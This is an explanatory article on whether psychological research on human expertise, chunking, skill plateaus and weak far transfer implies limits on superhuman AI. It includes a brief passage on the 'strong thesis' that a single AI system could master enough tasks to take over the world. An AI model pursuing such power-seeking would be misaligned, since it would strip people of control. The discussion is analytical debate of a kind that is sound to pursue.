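# What human expertise and transfer of learning say about the limits of superhuman AI

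## What is the argument from human expertise against general superhuman AI?

The argument from human expertise holds that no artificial intelligence (AI) will be far better than people at everything, because AI will meet limits similar to those psychologists have found in people. Outstanding performers usually stand out at one thing, practice at that thing seldom helps with unrelated things, and improvement slows down and eventually stops. Critics accept much of the psychology but argue that it describes what a human brain can learn in a human lifetime, so the same limits need not apply to machines.

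Whether the argument is right matters because some of the most alarming forecasts about AI assume a machine that outclasses people at almost everything. The psychological research behind the argument long predates both these forecasts and computers. As Sala and Gobet point out in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), researchers have studied for over a century whether learning carries over from one subject to another.

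### What the terms mean

Expertise is exceptionally high performance at a task or in a field. Bourne, Kole and Healy (2014), in *Expertise*, give as examples the musician Yo-Yo Ma, the golfer Tiger Woods and the appraisers on the television programme *Antiques Roadshow*. To measure expertise, researchers need a stricter test than fame. According to *An emerging paradigm*, a paper on mental imagery, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson asked for consistently superior performance on a set of tasks that represent the field and that anybody can be given. A famous wine critic who cannot tell two wines apart blindfolded would fail that test.

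Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. Near transfer occurs between tasks that are much alike. For example, Sala and Gobet note that someone who knows how to use a Samsung phone can use an iPhone. Similarly, someone who can cook spaghetti Bolognese will find it easier to learn to cook chicken pasta. Far transfer occurs between tasks that share little, and would include Latin lessons improving a pupil's mathematics. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give algebra helping with geometry as an example of near transfer and algebra helping with Chinese as an example of far transfer. They acknowledge that the distinction is qualitative and that some cases are ambiguous.

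A ceiling is the best performance a task allows to any performer, human or not. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling because a careful ten-year-old can learn never to lose, and even a supercomputer can do no better than draw against that child. People can stop improving before they reach a task's ceiling. An office worker who has typed fifty words a minute for twenty years has levelled off, but plenty of people type faster. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, an article on the psychology of skill, separates temporary halts in learning from final ones, partly to tell real limits from "spurious limits".

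A machine is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human under stated conditions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised a scale whose top performance grade is for systems that outperform 100 percent of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adapts the scale, puts the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold in that grade as narrow systems. The original scale had only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The objection is fair, because a machine might be superhuman in forty fields out of four hundred, and neither "narrow" nor "general" describes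 that well.

General superhuman capability means that a single system outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The same system would, for example, do a family's taxes better than the best accountant, teach the children fractions better than the best teacher, and read an X-ray better than the best radiologist.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a superintelligence. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at almost everything, from creative work in science to getting on with others and showing good sense. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from the better-known definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in nearly every domain of interest. In the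 1998 paper, a network of computers could qualify as one intellect, but a company or the scientific community could not, whatever it achieved, because it is worse than a single brain at many things. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Some recent writers use a more demanding definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system more capable than large organisations of people, so beating every individual expert would not be enough.

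### The argument step by step

The argument itself is short.

1. People reach excellence in particular fields, and rarely in more than one or two.
2. Training in one field seldom improves performance in a distant one.
3. With practice, performance rises quickly, then slowly, then levels off.
4. People are the best example of general intelligence that anyone has to study.
5. Therefore machines will face similar limits.

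A good deal of research supports steps 1 and 2. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) collects cases of expertise that does not carry over to other fields. Neurologists do poorly when they diagnose heart patients. Radiologists, whose job is to search images for small anomalies, did no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in a *Where's Waldo?* picture. Sala and Gobet concluded in 2017 that training rarely produces far transfer. By 2022 they put the average far-transfer effect at zero, after correcting for placebo effects and publication bias.

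The levelling off in step 3 is also easy to observe. *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* (Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual course of practice on a new task, in which gains shrink from trial to trial and performance tends to flatten, though further gains may emerge after a long delay. Step 3 is therefore accurate about people, but it is weak evidence about the best performance a task allows, because people can stop improving well before that point. Ericsson's explanation, summarised in The Incidental Economist's *Why skills plateau*, is that after 50 hours or so people seldom make very bad mistakes, so they stop paying attention and therefore stop learning. On this account, a driver who is no better after thirty years on the road than after two stopped improving for lack of a reason to, before reaching any ceiling.

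Step 4 is nearly unavoidable because no other species offers a comparable record. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) bases its measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the aspects of human cognition that such a system should match. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the premise that human intelligence is general in any meaningful sense. They think people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. If they are right, a general machine would have no precedent, but people would also be a poorer guide to what machines can do.

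Step 5, the contested one, moves from claims about people to a prediction about machines. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post on his blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones argues that because people spend years specialising and do not easily carry their skills between domains, "we should probably expect the same for AI". That holds only if whatever limits people also limits machines.

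Some limits on what people can do come from a lack of time, and others come from the task itself. Nobody is both a leading concert pianist and a leading heart surgeon, because each career takes many years of daily work and a life has room for only so many. Nobody correctly predicts the toss of a fair coin more than half the time in the long run either, because the tosses are random. A machine would face the same limit with the coin, but whether it would run out of time to master both careers depends on how fast it learns and how much of its learning can run in parallel. The psychological findings include both kinds of limit without separating them, and much of the debate is about which limits are of which kind.

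### Three conclusions that need separating

People who accept step 5 draw different conclusions from it. Some make a breadth claim, that no single system will be superhuman in nearly every field. Others make a margin claim, that in many important tasks machines can beat the best people only slightly. Others make a pace claim, that machines will master fields one by one, and therefore slowly. The claims often appear together, but any one can be true while the other two are false. An imaginary hospital, representing cognitive work in general, illustrates this.

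Suppose the hospital has bought twelve AI systems, all of which arrived within eighteen months. One reads scans, another plans operations, and another calculates drug doses. Each is as far ahead of the best specialist as Stockfish is ahead of Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human chess player. Yet none can do another's job, and nobody ever manages to build one that can. In this case, the breadth claim is true and the other two are false. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such machines "savant" AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that these systems surpass people in restricted uses and fall far below them elsewhere.

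Chess gives an idea of how far a machine can outperform the best humans. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chess engine Stockfish at 3545 and Magnus Carlsen at 2839 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games.

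Suppose instead that one system took over every department in the same year. It gets 91 of every 100 difficult diagnoses right, where the best human diagnostician gets 90, because the available tests do not provide enough information to diagnose the other nine. Its lead is about as small in every other job it does. Only the margin claim is true of this hospital.

In a case where only the pace claim holds, the single system is far better than the best people in every specialty it has learned, but its makers had to teach it each one from scratch. Radiology took four years and anaesthetics another five, and the rest will take until the end of the century. The breadth and margin claims both fail because one machine eventually becomes far better than people at everything.

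The steps of the argument do not support the three claims equally. The breadth claim draws on single-field excellence and on the failure of far transfer. The pace claim needs mainly the failure of transfer, since a machine would have to start afresh in medicine if nothing it learned in law helped it there. The margin claim needs a ceiling just above the best human performance, and the fact that people level off does not show that such a ceiling exists. Evidence can settle one claim without settling the others. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen shows that there was a lot of room above the best humans in chess, but it does not show whether one system can master everything.

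The breadth and margin claims each rule out superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Anyone who holds the breadth claim must deny that a machine will excel in nearly every domain, and anyone who holds the margin claim must deny that it will be far ahead in all of them. Someone who holds only the pace claim can agree that superintelligence is coming and dispute the date.

### Weak and strong superintelligence

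Lee divides the belief in superintelligence differently, into a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that growing computer power will eventually make AI systems superhuman at most or all cognitive tasks. The strong thesis is that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. Lee doubts that humans have any "special sauce" that machines must lack, and thinks the weak thesis may well be true, but he rejects the strong one.

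The weak thesis is compatible with the breadth, margin and pace claims. It would be true if many machines, each slightly better than the best person at its own job, arrived over a century. A reader who accepts every step of the argument may therefore still expect machines to overtake people at most things. The claims count more heavily against the strong thesis, which requires a single system to arrive quickly and presumably to have a comfortable lead over people. But the breadth claim does not refute the strong thesis outright, because "a wide range of tasks" is less than "nearly every field". A machine that was bad at poetry and baking might still be superhuman at enough of the tasks that matter for seizing power.

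Lee objects that knowledge of one field is of little use in another, so he expects many AIs with different strengths. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also argue for specialised systems, and they expect these systems to surpass people. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor describes AI as a "normal technology", relies on the margin claim. He argues in slides for a World Bank conference that "most tasks aren't like chess". Hugh-Jones makes the pace claim, and grants that it could hold even if an AI's basic cognitive abilities were superhuman.

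Others use the same research to argue the other side. Sotala reviewed the work on expertise and concluded that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, despite real limits to prediction. Kilov accepts that human expertise is narrow and brittle, but argues that if it counts as intelligence in people, a machine made of millions of specialised modules could count as generally intelligent too.

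## How do people become experts, and why does the skill stay in one field?

People become experts mainly by learning to recognise situations. Over years of practice they store many patterns from their field and learn what each one means and how to respond. An experienced driver who sees a ball bounce into the road brakes because a child may be running after it, while a learner is still thinking about the ball. Patterns from one field rarely appear in another, so most of the skill stays in the field where the expert learned it.

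Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's account of a fire lieutenant and his crew who were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was too quiet for that much heat. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. More likely, he knew what kitchen fires are like, and this one did not fit. A novice would have had to reason it out, probably without knowing that the noise mattered.

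### What a chess master sees

Much of the evidence comes from chess, partly because Elo ratings measure skill precisely. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think. He found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but they consider better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

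In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up on an empty board. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

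The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember chunks, which are familiar patterns that they store and recognise as single units. A king behind three pawns is four pieces to a beginner but can be one chunk to a master. Short-term memory, which lasts a few seconds, holds only about five chunks. If each chunk contains four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 or more pieces. Readers of English do the same with letters, so they can remember "elephant" after a glance but would struggle with "tnhpeeal".

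The master seemed to rely on these small patterns more than on memories of whole games. In another test, he recognised four of nine positions from published games, but he rebuilt those four only slightly better than the other five, with 83 percent of the pieces correct against 79 percent.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later research corrected their result for random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments, and in all but Chase and Simon's the strongest players did better than the weakest on random boards. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled only about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* (Gobet and Waters) also found an effect of skill in tests of 36 players on boards randomised in various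 ways. The chunk explanation would predict this effect, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by accident, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

Other findings required a bigger change to the theory. A distracting task had little effect on masters' recall, though it should have wiped out chunks kept only in short-term memory. Masters could also remember several boards seen one after another. Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* explains these findings with template theory. A template is a large chunk with empty slots. A master who recognises a common opening immediately knows where perhaps a dozen pieces are and only has to fill in the others. In Gobet and Simon's computer model, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes only a quarter of a second. In their experiment, this knowledge let masters remember about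 as much of a real position after one second as players one level below them remembered after ten.

The usual order-of-magnitude estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly as many as the words in an educated person's vocabulary. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the true number might be less than half that, because a master could use one chunk for the same pattern in white or black, or on different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this by showing players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence but moves the pieces to other squares. Players remembered the mirrored positions less well, and so did a computer model of chess memory, whose average score fell from about 65 percent to 53 percent. Gobet and Simon concluded that a chunk is a pattern in a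 particular place, and that 50,000 was about right.

If a chess pattern is less useful on the other side of the board, it is unlikely to help much in chemistry. But chess masters also know tens of thousands of words, which suggests that one person can hold more than one large store of knowledge. Chunking explains why people have to build each store separately. That supports the claim that mastery comes one field at a time better than it supports the claim that no single system can master nearly all fields.

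Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level of chess takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study. Memorizing chunks may be a small part of that work, since 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each would take about 111 hours. Players presumably spend most of the remaining time coming across the patterns and learning which moves suit them.

### How a student learned to remember eighty digits

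In the late 1970s Ericsson and William Chase, of Carnegie Mellon University, paid an undergraduate to remember numbers. Their papers call him SF, and Ericsson later identified him as Steve Faloon. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes his memory as average and his intelligence as average for a college student. An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he got them wrong. He did this for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for more than two years.

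SF began with a normal span of about seven digits. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth he improved sharply and for the first time reported using a code.

SF was a keen long-distance runner, and he had begun treating groups of digits as race times. The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time. He later added ages for groups that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. After about 100 sessions he could code 95 percent of the digit sequences, mostly as times. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he had reached 38 digits after about six months and 70 a year later. He eventually averaged about 80.

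The code turned three or four meaningless digits into one memorable item, but eighty digits still make more than twenty items, and nobody can keep that many in order in short-term memory. So SF also developed what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a fixed arrangement of places in long-term memory where he could put each item. He grouped the race times into sets and the sets into larger sets. To recall the digits, he went through the places in order.

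Chase and Ericsson checked that he was not holding all the digits in short-term memory. In one experiment they made him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before he recalled the digits. He forgot almost nothing except the last few, which he normally repeated to himself until it was time to speak. By the end of the two years he could also recall more than 90 percent of the digits from a whole session after it was over, up from almost none at the start.

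His short-term memory had not grown. When Chase and Ericsson tested him on consonants after three months of practice, he could remember about six. His knowledge of running made him extraordinary with digits because he could code them as race times. He could not do this with letters such as R, K and T, so he had nothing to put in the places he had prepared.

SF's skill also depended on which digits he was given. Before he had started remembering digits as ages, Chase and Ericsson gave him sequences that he could not turn into running times, and his span at first dropped almost to its original level. When they gave him sequences made up entirely of possible running times, his average span rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5.

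SF did adapt to the awkward sequences. The digits 564 are not a valid time, because 64 seconds is more than a minute, so he converted them to 6:04 and remembered that he had done so. He also divided the sequences differently, which let him find times that the experimenters had not expected. These changes kept his average for the session within about 20 percent of normal. He could adjust his method to slightly different material, as long as it was still digits.

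Chase and Ericsson taught SF's system to another runner, who after about 75 hours was doing slightly better than SF had at the same stage. Most of SF's achievement therefore seems to come from his method rather than from some unusual trait that no test detected.

Other memory experts have even narrower skills. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues studied Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi but had a normal digit span, in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*. Lu memorised pi at his own pace, whereas a digit-span test allows about a second per digit, and his skill at the slow task did not carry over to the fast one.

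### How well experts cope with change

If experts depend on familiar patterns, changes within their own field should cause them trouble. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov calls both this and the failure of skill to carry over to similar fields "brittleness". There is evidence for brittleness, but it is uneven.

In his later paper on AI, Kilov describes an experiment in which Sternberg and Frensch made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge. The more expert the players were, the harder they found it to adapt. He also cites a study by Marchant and colleagues in which expert accountants had more difficulty than novices in applying a tax law that had replaced an older one. Both results look like negative transfer, in which learning one task makes performance on another worse. An accountant who has given the same answer for twenty years has to suppress it as well as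 learn the new one. But more difficulty in adapting does not necessarily mean a worse result, since a rule change could hurt a bridge champion's play more than a beginner's and the champion could still win.

The evidence about surgeons is weaker. Kilov cites a study of a virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery, in which surgeons' scores were unrelated to their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had performed. Only previous experience with that simulator predicted who did well. Kilov concludes that surgical skill is extremely specific. But he also cites a study in which simulator scores were a poor guide to performance with patients, so the simulator may have been a poor test of surgery. If so, the first study is little evidence that surgical skill is specific.

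Chess provides a clearer test. Kilov reports that experts who had repeatedly used one solution overlooked a better one on the next puzzle, while less experienced players found it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) measured the effect with problems that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But the more expert the players were, the less it affected them, which is not the pattern that Kilov's summary suggests.

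Experts seem to adapt best when a new situation contains familiar parts. Gobet and Simon, in their paper on distorted positions, describe two experiments by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma that show this. In one, Saariluoma made new chess positions by combining a quarter of the board from each of four real games. Players remembered these positions about as well as real ones. In the other, he swapped two quarters of a single real position. Players remembered the moved quarters even less well than random positions.

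Many new situations at work resemble the boards made from four games. A family doctor may never have seen a patient with diabetes, a broken wrist and a fear of needles, but she has probably dealt with each problem separately. Kilov similarly says that experts often look flexible because they have met so many variations. He accepts that some ideas carry over between fields. Physicists use the same inverse square law for gravity and electric charges. But in experiments, people seldom make such connections without a hint.

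Kilov also suggests why brittleness might increase with skill. Magnus Carlsen could beat Kilov with any opening, but against another top player only a few openings would be good enough. As the standard rises, fewer responses meet it, so a player's knowledge has to be more exact. Kilov compares this to the difference between a pocketknife and a corkscrew, which is much better at opening wine but almost useless for anything else.

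### Why improvement slows

Psychologists often describe the shrinking gains from practice with a power law. If T is the time a task takes and N is the number of times a person has done it, then

T = a × N^(−b)

where a is the time on the first attempt and b measures how fast the person improves. Each doubling of practice reduces the time by the same proportion. Suppose that somebody takes 100 seconds to solve a puzzle the first time, and that every doubling saves a fifth. The second attempt takes 80 seconds and the fourth takes 64. The 1,024th takes about 11 seconds, but the last 512 attempts have saved fewer than three seconds between them. This person is still improving, although it would be easy to think otherwise.

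Chunking offers one reason for the pattern. Players see common arrangements of pieces early and often, so the chunks they learn later are likely to be rarer. In Gobet and Simon's model of chess memory, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 chunks helped about as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

Delaney, Reder and colleagues argue in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that the power law of practice applies separately to each strategy a person uses on a task. A new strategy can remove whole steps, often by replacing a calculation with a single memory. For example, a child who adds seven and eight on her fingers gradually counts faster, and then one day she remembers that the answer is fifteen.

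SF's progress followed the same pattern. By about the thirtieth session he could remember 18 digits. He remembered 12 of them as three four-digit race times and repeated the other six to himself. When he tried to add more times, he lost track of their order and stopped improving. On day 32 he began to group the times into sets, and his span rose again.

He stalled a second time when he had more than four groups of four digits followed by more than four groups of three. On day 96 he tried to use the middle group as a marker, which did not work. On day 109 he divided his sets into smaller ones, and he was soon improving rapidly. His limit would have seemed to be about nine digits in his first week, about 18 at the first plateau and a little over 30 at the second.

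In *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, a Nautilus extract from his book with Robert Pool, Ericsson concludes from this that people who are stuck usually need to try something different rather than try harder. They also need a specific goal, full attention, feedback on their mistakes, and tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. Ericsson called the most effective form of this training deliberate practice. Ordinary experience often provides none of these things. Ericsson and Pool report that doctors with 20 or 30 years of experience do worse on some objective measures than doctors two or three years out of medical school.

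Researchers disagree about how much deliberate practice explains. Ericsson and Pool attribute extraordinary ability mostly to it, citing how far standards have risen. Johnny Hayes won the 1908 Olympic marathon in 2 hours 55 minutes, a world record, and by 2016 the record was under 2 hours 3 minutes. Inborn ability cannot have improved that much in a century. The psychologist Brooke Macnamara and her colleagues argue that deliberate practice accounts for much less of the difference between performers than Ericsson believed.

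Both sides could be partly right, because practice can improve everyone's performance without explaining why some people perform better than others. If all the runners in a race had trained equally well, training would explain none of the differences in their times, although none of them could have run so fast without it. SF's case cannot settle the question, because it shows that an average student could improve enormously, but not whether another student would have improved as much in the same number of hours.

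For the argument about AI, the plateaus matter more than the dispute about talent. The margin claim requires the best people to be close to the ceiling already, but SF twice stopped improving at levels well below what he could eventually do. His final level of about 80 digits was not the human limit either, since later subjects reached 100. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world class memorist* (2017) describes a man, FW, who surpassed earlier digit-span experts by using well-known memory techniques and training for speed. The ceiling for the task itself is far higher, since the tape recorder Ericsson kept running during SF's sessions could have played back thousands of digits without a mistake.

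## Does training in one field make people better at another?

Training in one field usually makes people better at that field and at very similar tasks, but does little for anything else. SF was an extreme case, since his digit training left his memory for consonants no better than average. Psychologists have studied this pattern since 1901 and still disagree about whether some kinds of training, especially music lessons, have broader benefits. There is good evidence, however, that ordinary schooling raises scores on intelligence tests.

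### Shared elements

Teachers around 1900 often claimed that schoolwork improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. People practised a narrow task, such as marking every word on a printed page that contained both an e and an s. Before and after the practice, they tried similar tasks, such as marking words with other pairs of letters or finding misspelled words.

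Practice helped with the trained task, but the gains on other tasks were inconsistent. One person, W, spent about 250 minutes marking verbs. W's time on that task fell from 617 seconds to 431, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W saved less than two minutes out of nearly 43 but made 50 errors instead of 15. Another person, T, marked verbs for 90 minutes and was then hardly any faster at marking other parts of speech, but made four errors instead of 15.

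People can also get faster just by taking a test twice. To measure this effect, Thorndike and Woodworth gave three of the tests to eight other people, then gave them the same tests again with no practice in between. Their times fell by 5 to 14 percent, though they missed more words. Some of the trained group's gain in speed would therefore have appeared without training.

These experiments were tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. People who had practised with e and s improved most in accuracy when they looked on similar pages for s and p, or for e and r, pairs that each share a letter with the trained pair. To explain this, Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice carries over only where two tasks have elements in common, such as a letter to look for or a way of moving the eyes down a column. The idea fits well with chunking, since a pattern of chess pieces seldom turns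 up outside chess.

An element can also be a habit. In a companion experiment, people practised guessing the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised on than on others. The exception had formed a habit of correcting for a tendency to guess too low, which helps with any shape.

The theory is plausible but hard to refute, because its defenders can decide whether two tasks share an element after seeing whether training carried over between them. A fair test needs two tasks that share an element the researcher has chosen in advance.

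### The general and the tumour

A puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker is one such test. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, both with his help.

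For *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to attack at the same time. In the first experiment, ten students read the story and were told to use it as a hint, and all ten eventually proposed the matching solution. None of the ten students who had not read the story did.

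In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak hid the connection by asking 27 students to memorise three stories, including the one about the general, for what looked like a memory test. After a short break, the students tried the tumour problem. Twelve were told that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved it. Of the other 15, who got no hint, only three found all or part of the solution. Two of those three found only part of it and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps one student in 15 had made the connection.

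Both groups could recall about three-quarters of the story, so the students without the hint had not forgotten it. The hint also didn't explain how the story was relevant. The experiment therefore separates noticing that an analogy is relevant from applying it. Almost all the students could apply the story when given the hint, but few noticed on their own that it was relevant.

Gick and Holyoak then tried to make it easier for students to notice the connection between the story and the problem. When students memorised only the general's story, 41 percent solved the tumour problem without a hint. Another group spent ten minutes on the tumour problem, memorised the story, and then went back to the problem. Only 35 percent found the solution at that point, and a further 30 percent found it after a hint.

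The benefit of the hint seems robust. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt's thesis at Purdue University, repeated the comparison and again found that students did significantly better with a hint. Later experiments by Gick and Holyoak suggested that people make the connection more readily after reading two matching stories, though other researchers have not always found this.

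Applying an analogy can also be difficult, particularly when it involves calculation. Kilov cites an experiment in which students learned a method for working out how many plants to buy for a garden, then needed the same method to arrange the members of a band. Even when the experimenters told them which numbers in the two problems matched, only 50 to 68 percent succeeded.

A misleading analogy may do harm. In another version of Gick and Holyoak's story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, although the problem ruled out surgery. Five of the ten students who read no story made the same mistake, and with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

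A student who remembers three stories and knows that one is useful can try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak pointed out that this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost any memory might be relevant. Transfer can therefore fail for at least two reasons. People may know nothing that would help, or they may know something useful but not think of it. A learner that could search its knowledge more thoroughly would miss fewer connections, but searching would not supply knowledge it lacked.

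### What makes transfer far

According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some researchers think transfer is very hard to find and others think it is everywhere. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that much of the confusion arises because researchers compare different things but call them all far transfer. They propose nine dimensions for describing what people have learned and how different the new situation is. The table applies these dimensions to Gick and Holyoak's experiment with three stories.

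| Dimension | What can vary | The tumour experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A principle: divide a force, then bring it together |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | Choice of approach |
| Memory demands | Whether people must work out for themselves what to use | High without the hint, lower with it |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | From warfare to medicine |
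| Physical context | The place | The same place |
| Temporal context | The time between learning and use | Less than an hour |
| Functional context | The purpose of the activity | From a memory test to a puzzle |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Alone both times |
| Modality | Written, spoken or practical | Written both times |

The subject changed completely, but almost everything else stayed the same. It would be much harder for a doctor in a hospital, with a patient waiting, to remember a military history she had read on holiday twenty years earlier.

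Barnett and Ceci concluded that there was substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that researchers had not tested other critical conditions. They also argued that looking for a single number for the size of far transfer was misguided. Later researchers have looked for one anyway, mostly by combining studies of training programmes.

### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to Sala and Gobet. That is equivalent to seven or eight IQ points. Good musicians also tend to score well. But this doesn't show that chess or music makes people cleverer, because clever people may be more likely to take them up and succeed.

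To find out which explanation is right, researchers train one group and compare it with another. They usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If both groups take a test before and after the training, then

effect size = (gain of trained group − gain of control group) ÷ standard deviation before training

The effect size in a training study depends heavily on what the control group does during the training. Suppose that three school classes take a maths test, and each averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. For the next ten weeks, the first class has an hour of chess a week with a lively visiting teacher, and the second has nothing extra. When they retake the test, the chess class averages 57 and the second class averages 54. The effect size is the difference between their gains divided by the standard deviation, (7 − 4)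 ÷ 10, or 0.3, before the small correction that researchers often add for the number of participants. Chess seems to have improved the children's maths.

The third class spent its extra hour learning magic tricks from an equally lively teacher, and it also averages 57, so the effect of chess compared with this class is zero. Both classes with visiting teachers may have gained from the excitement of a new activity, or from trying harder because they expected to do better. The second class, which did nothing in place of the training, is called a passive control group, and the third, which did a different activity, is called an active control group.

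Sala and Gobet used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, to examine how chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training affect children's other skills. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A typical exercise is to watch a series of items and spot when one matches the item shown two places earlier. The average effect on other skills was 0.34 for chess lessons, 0.16 for music lessons and 0.12 for working-memory training.

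The benefits were smaller in comparisons with active control groups. For music, the effect was 0.25 in 64 comparisons with passive groups and 0.03 in 54 comparisons with active ones. For working memory, it was 0.18 in 34 comparisons with passive groups and 0.05 in 40 with active ones. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10.

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. This near transfer was about as large when compared with active control groups (an effect size of 0.44) as with passive ones (0.46), whereas far transfer mostly disappeared in comparisons with active groups.

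Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) then carried out a meta-analysis of meta-analyses, *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, covering 1,555 effects from 21,968 participants. The training programmes were working-memory training, music, chess, video games, and exergames, which combine mental games with exercise. The participants were children, including some with learning disabilities, and young and elderly adults.

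Sala and colleagues also tried to correct for publication bias. Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds an effect, and a small study needs a large effect to be statistically significant. As a result, small published studies tend to exaggerate. One way to correct for this is to see how the reported effects change as studies become more precise, then estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. These are the average effects before and after the corrections:

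| Type of transfer | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: working-memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far: working-memory training to other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far: all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With both corrections, near transfer was about twice as large in typically developing children as in adults. But Sala and colleagues suspect that even near transfer comes from people learning how to do a certain class of memory task, not from an improvement in their working memory. SF's progress with digits shows how that can happen.

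The average of exactly zero for far transfer is partly due to a choice of method. When their tests found no clear sign of a positive effect, Sala and colleagues generally used the corrected estimate closest to zero. This pushes the average towards zero and makes the programmes look more alike. The choice makes little difference, though, because the average with active control groups was only 0.04 before any correction for publication bias. In another analysis, which combined 134 samples with active control groups directly, the average was 0.03. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.07, and an effect of 0.07 would be worth about one IQ point.

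There is much less evidence about some individual programmes. Only three of the chess samples and four of the samples of older people playing video games had active control groups. Most studies were also small, with a median of about 20 people per group. A study would need about 175 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

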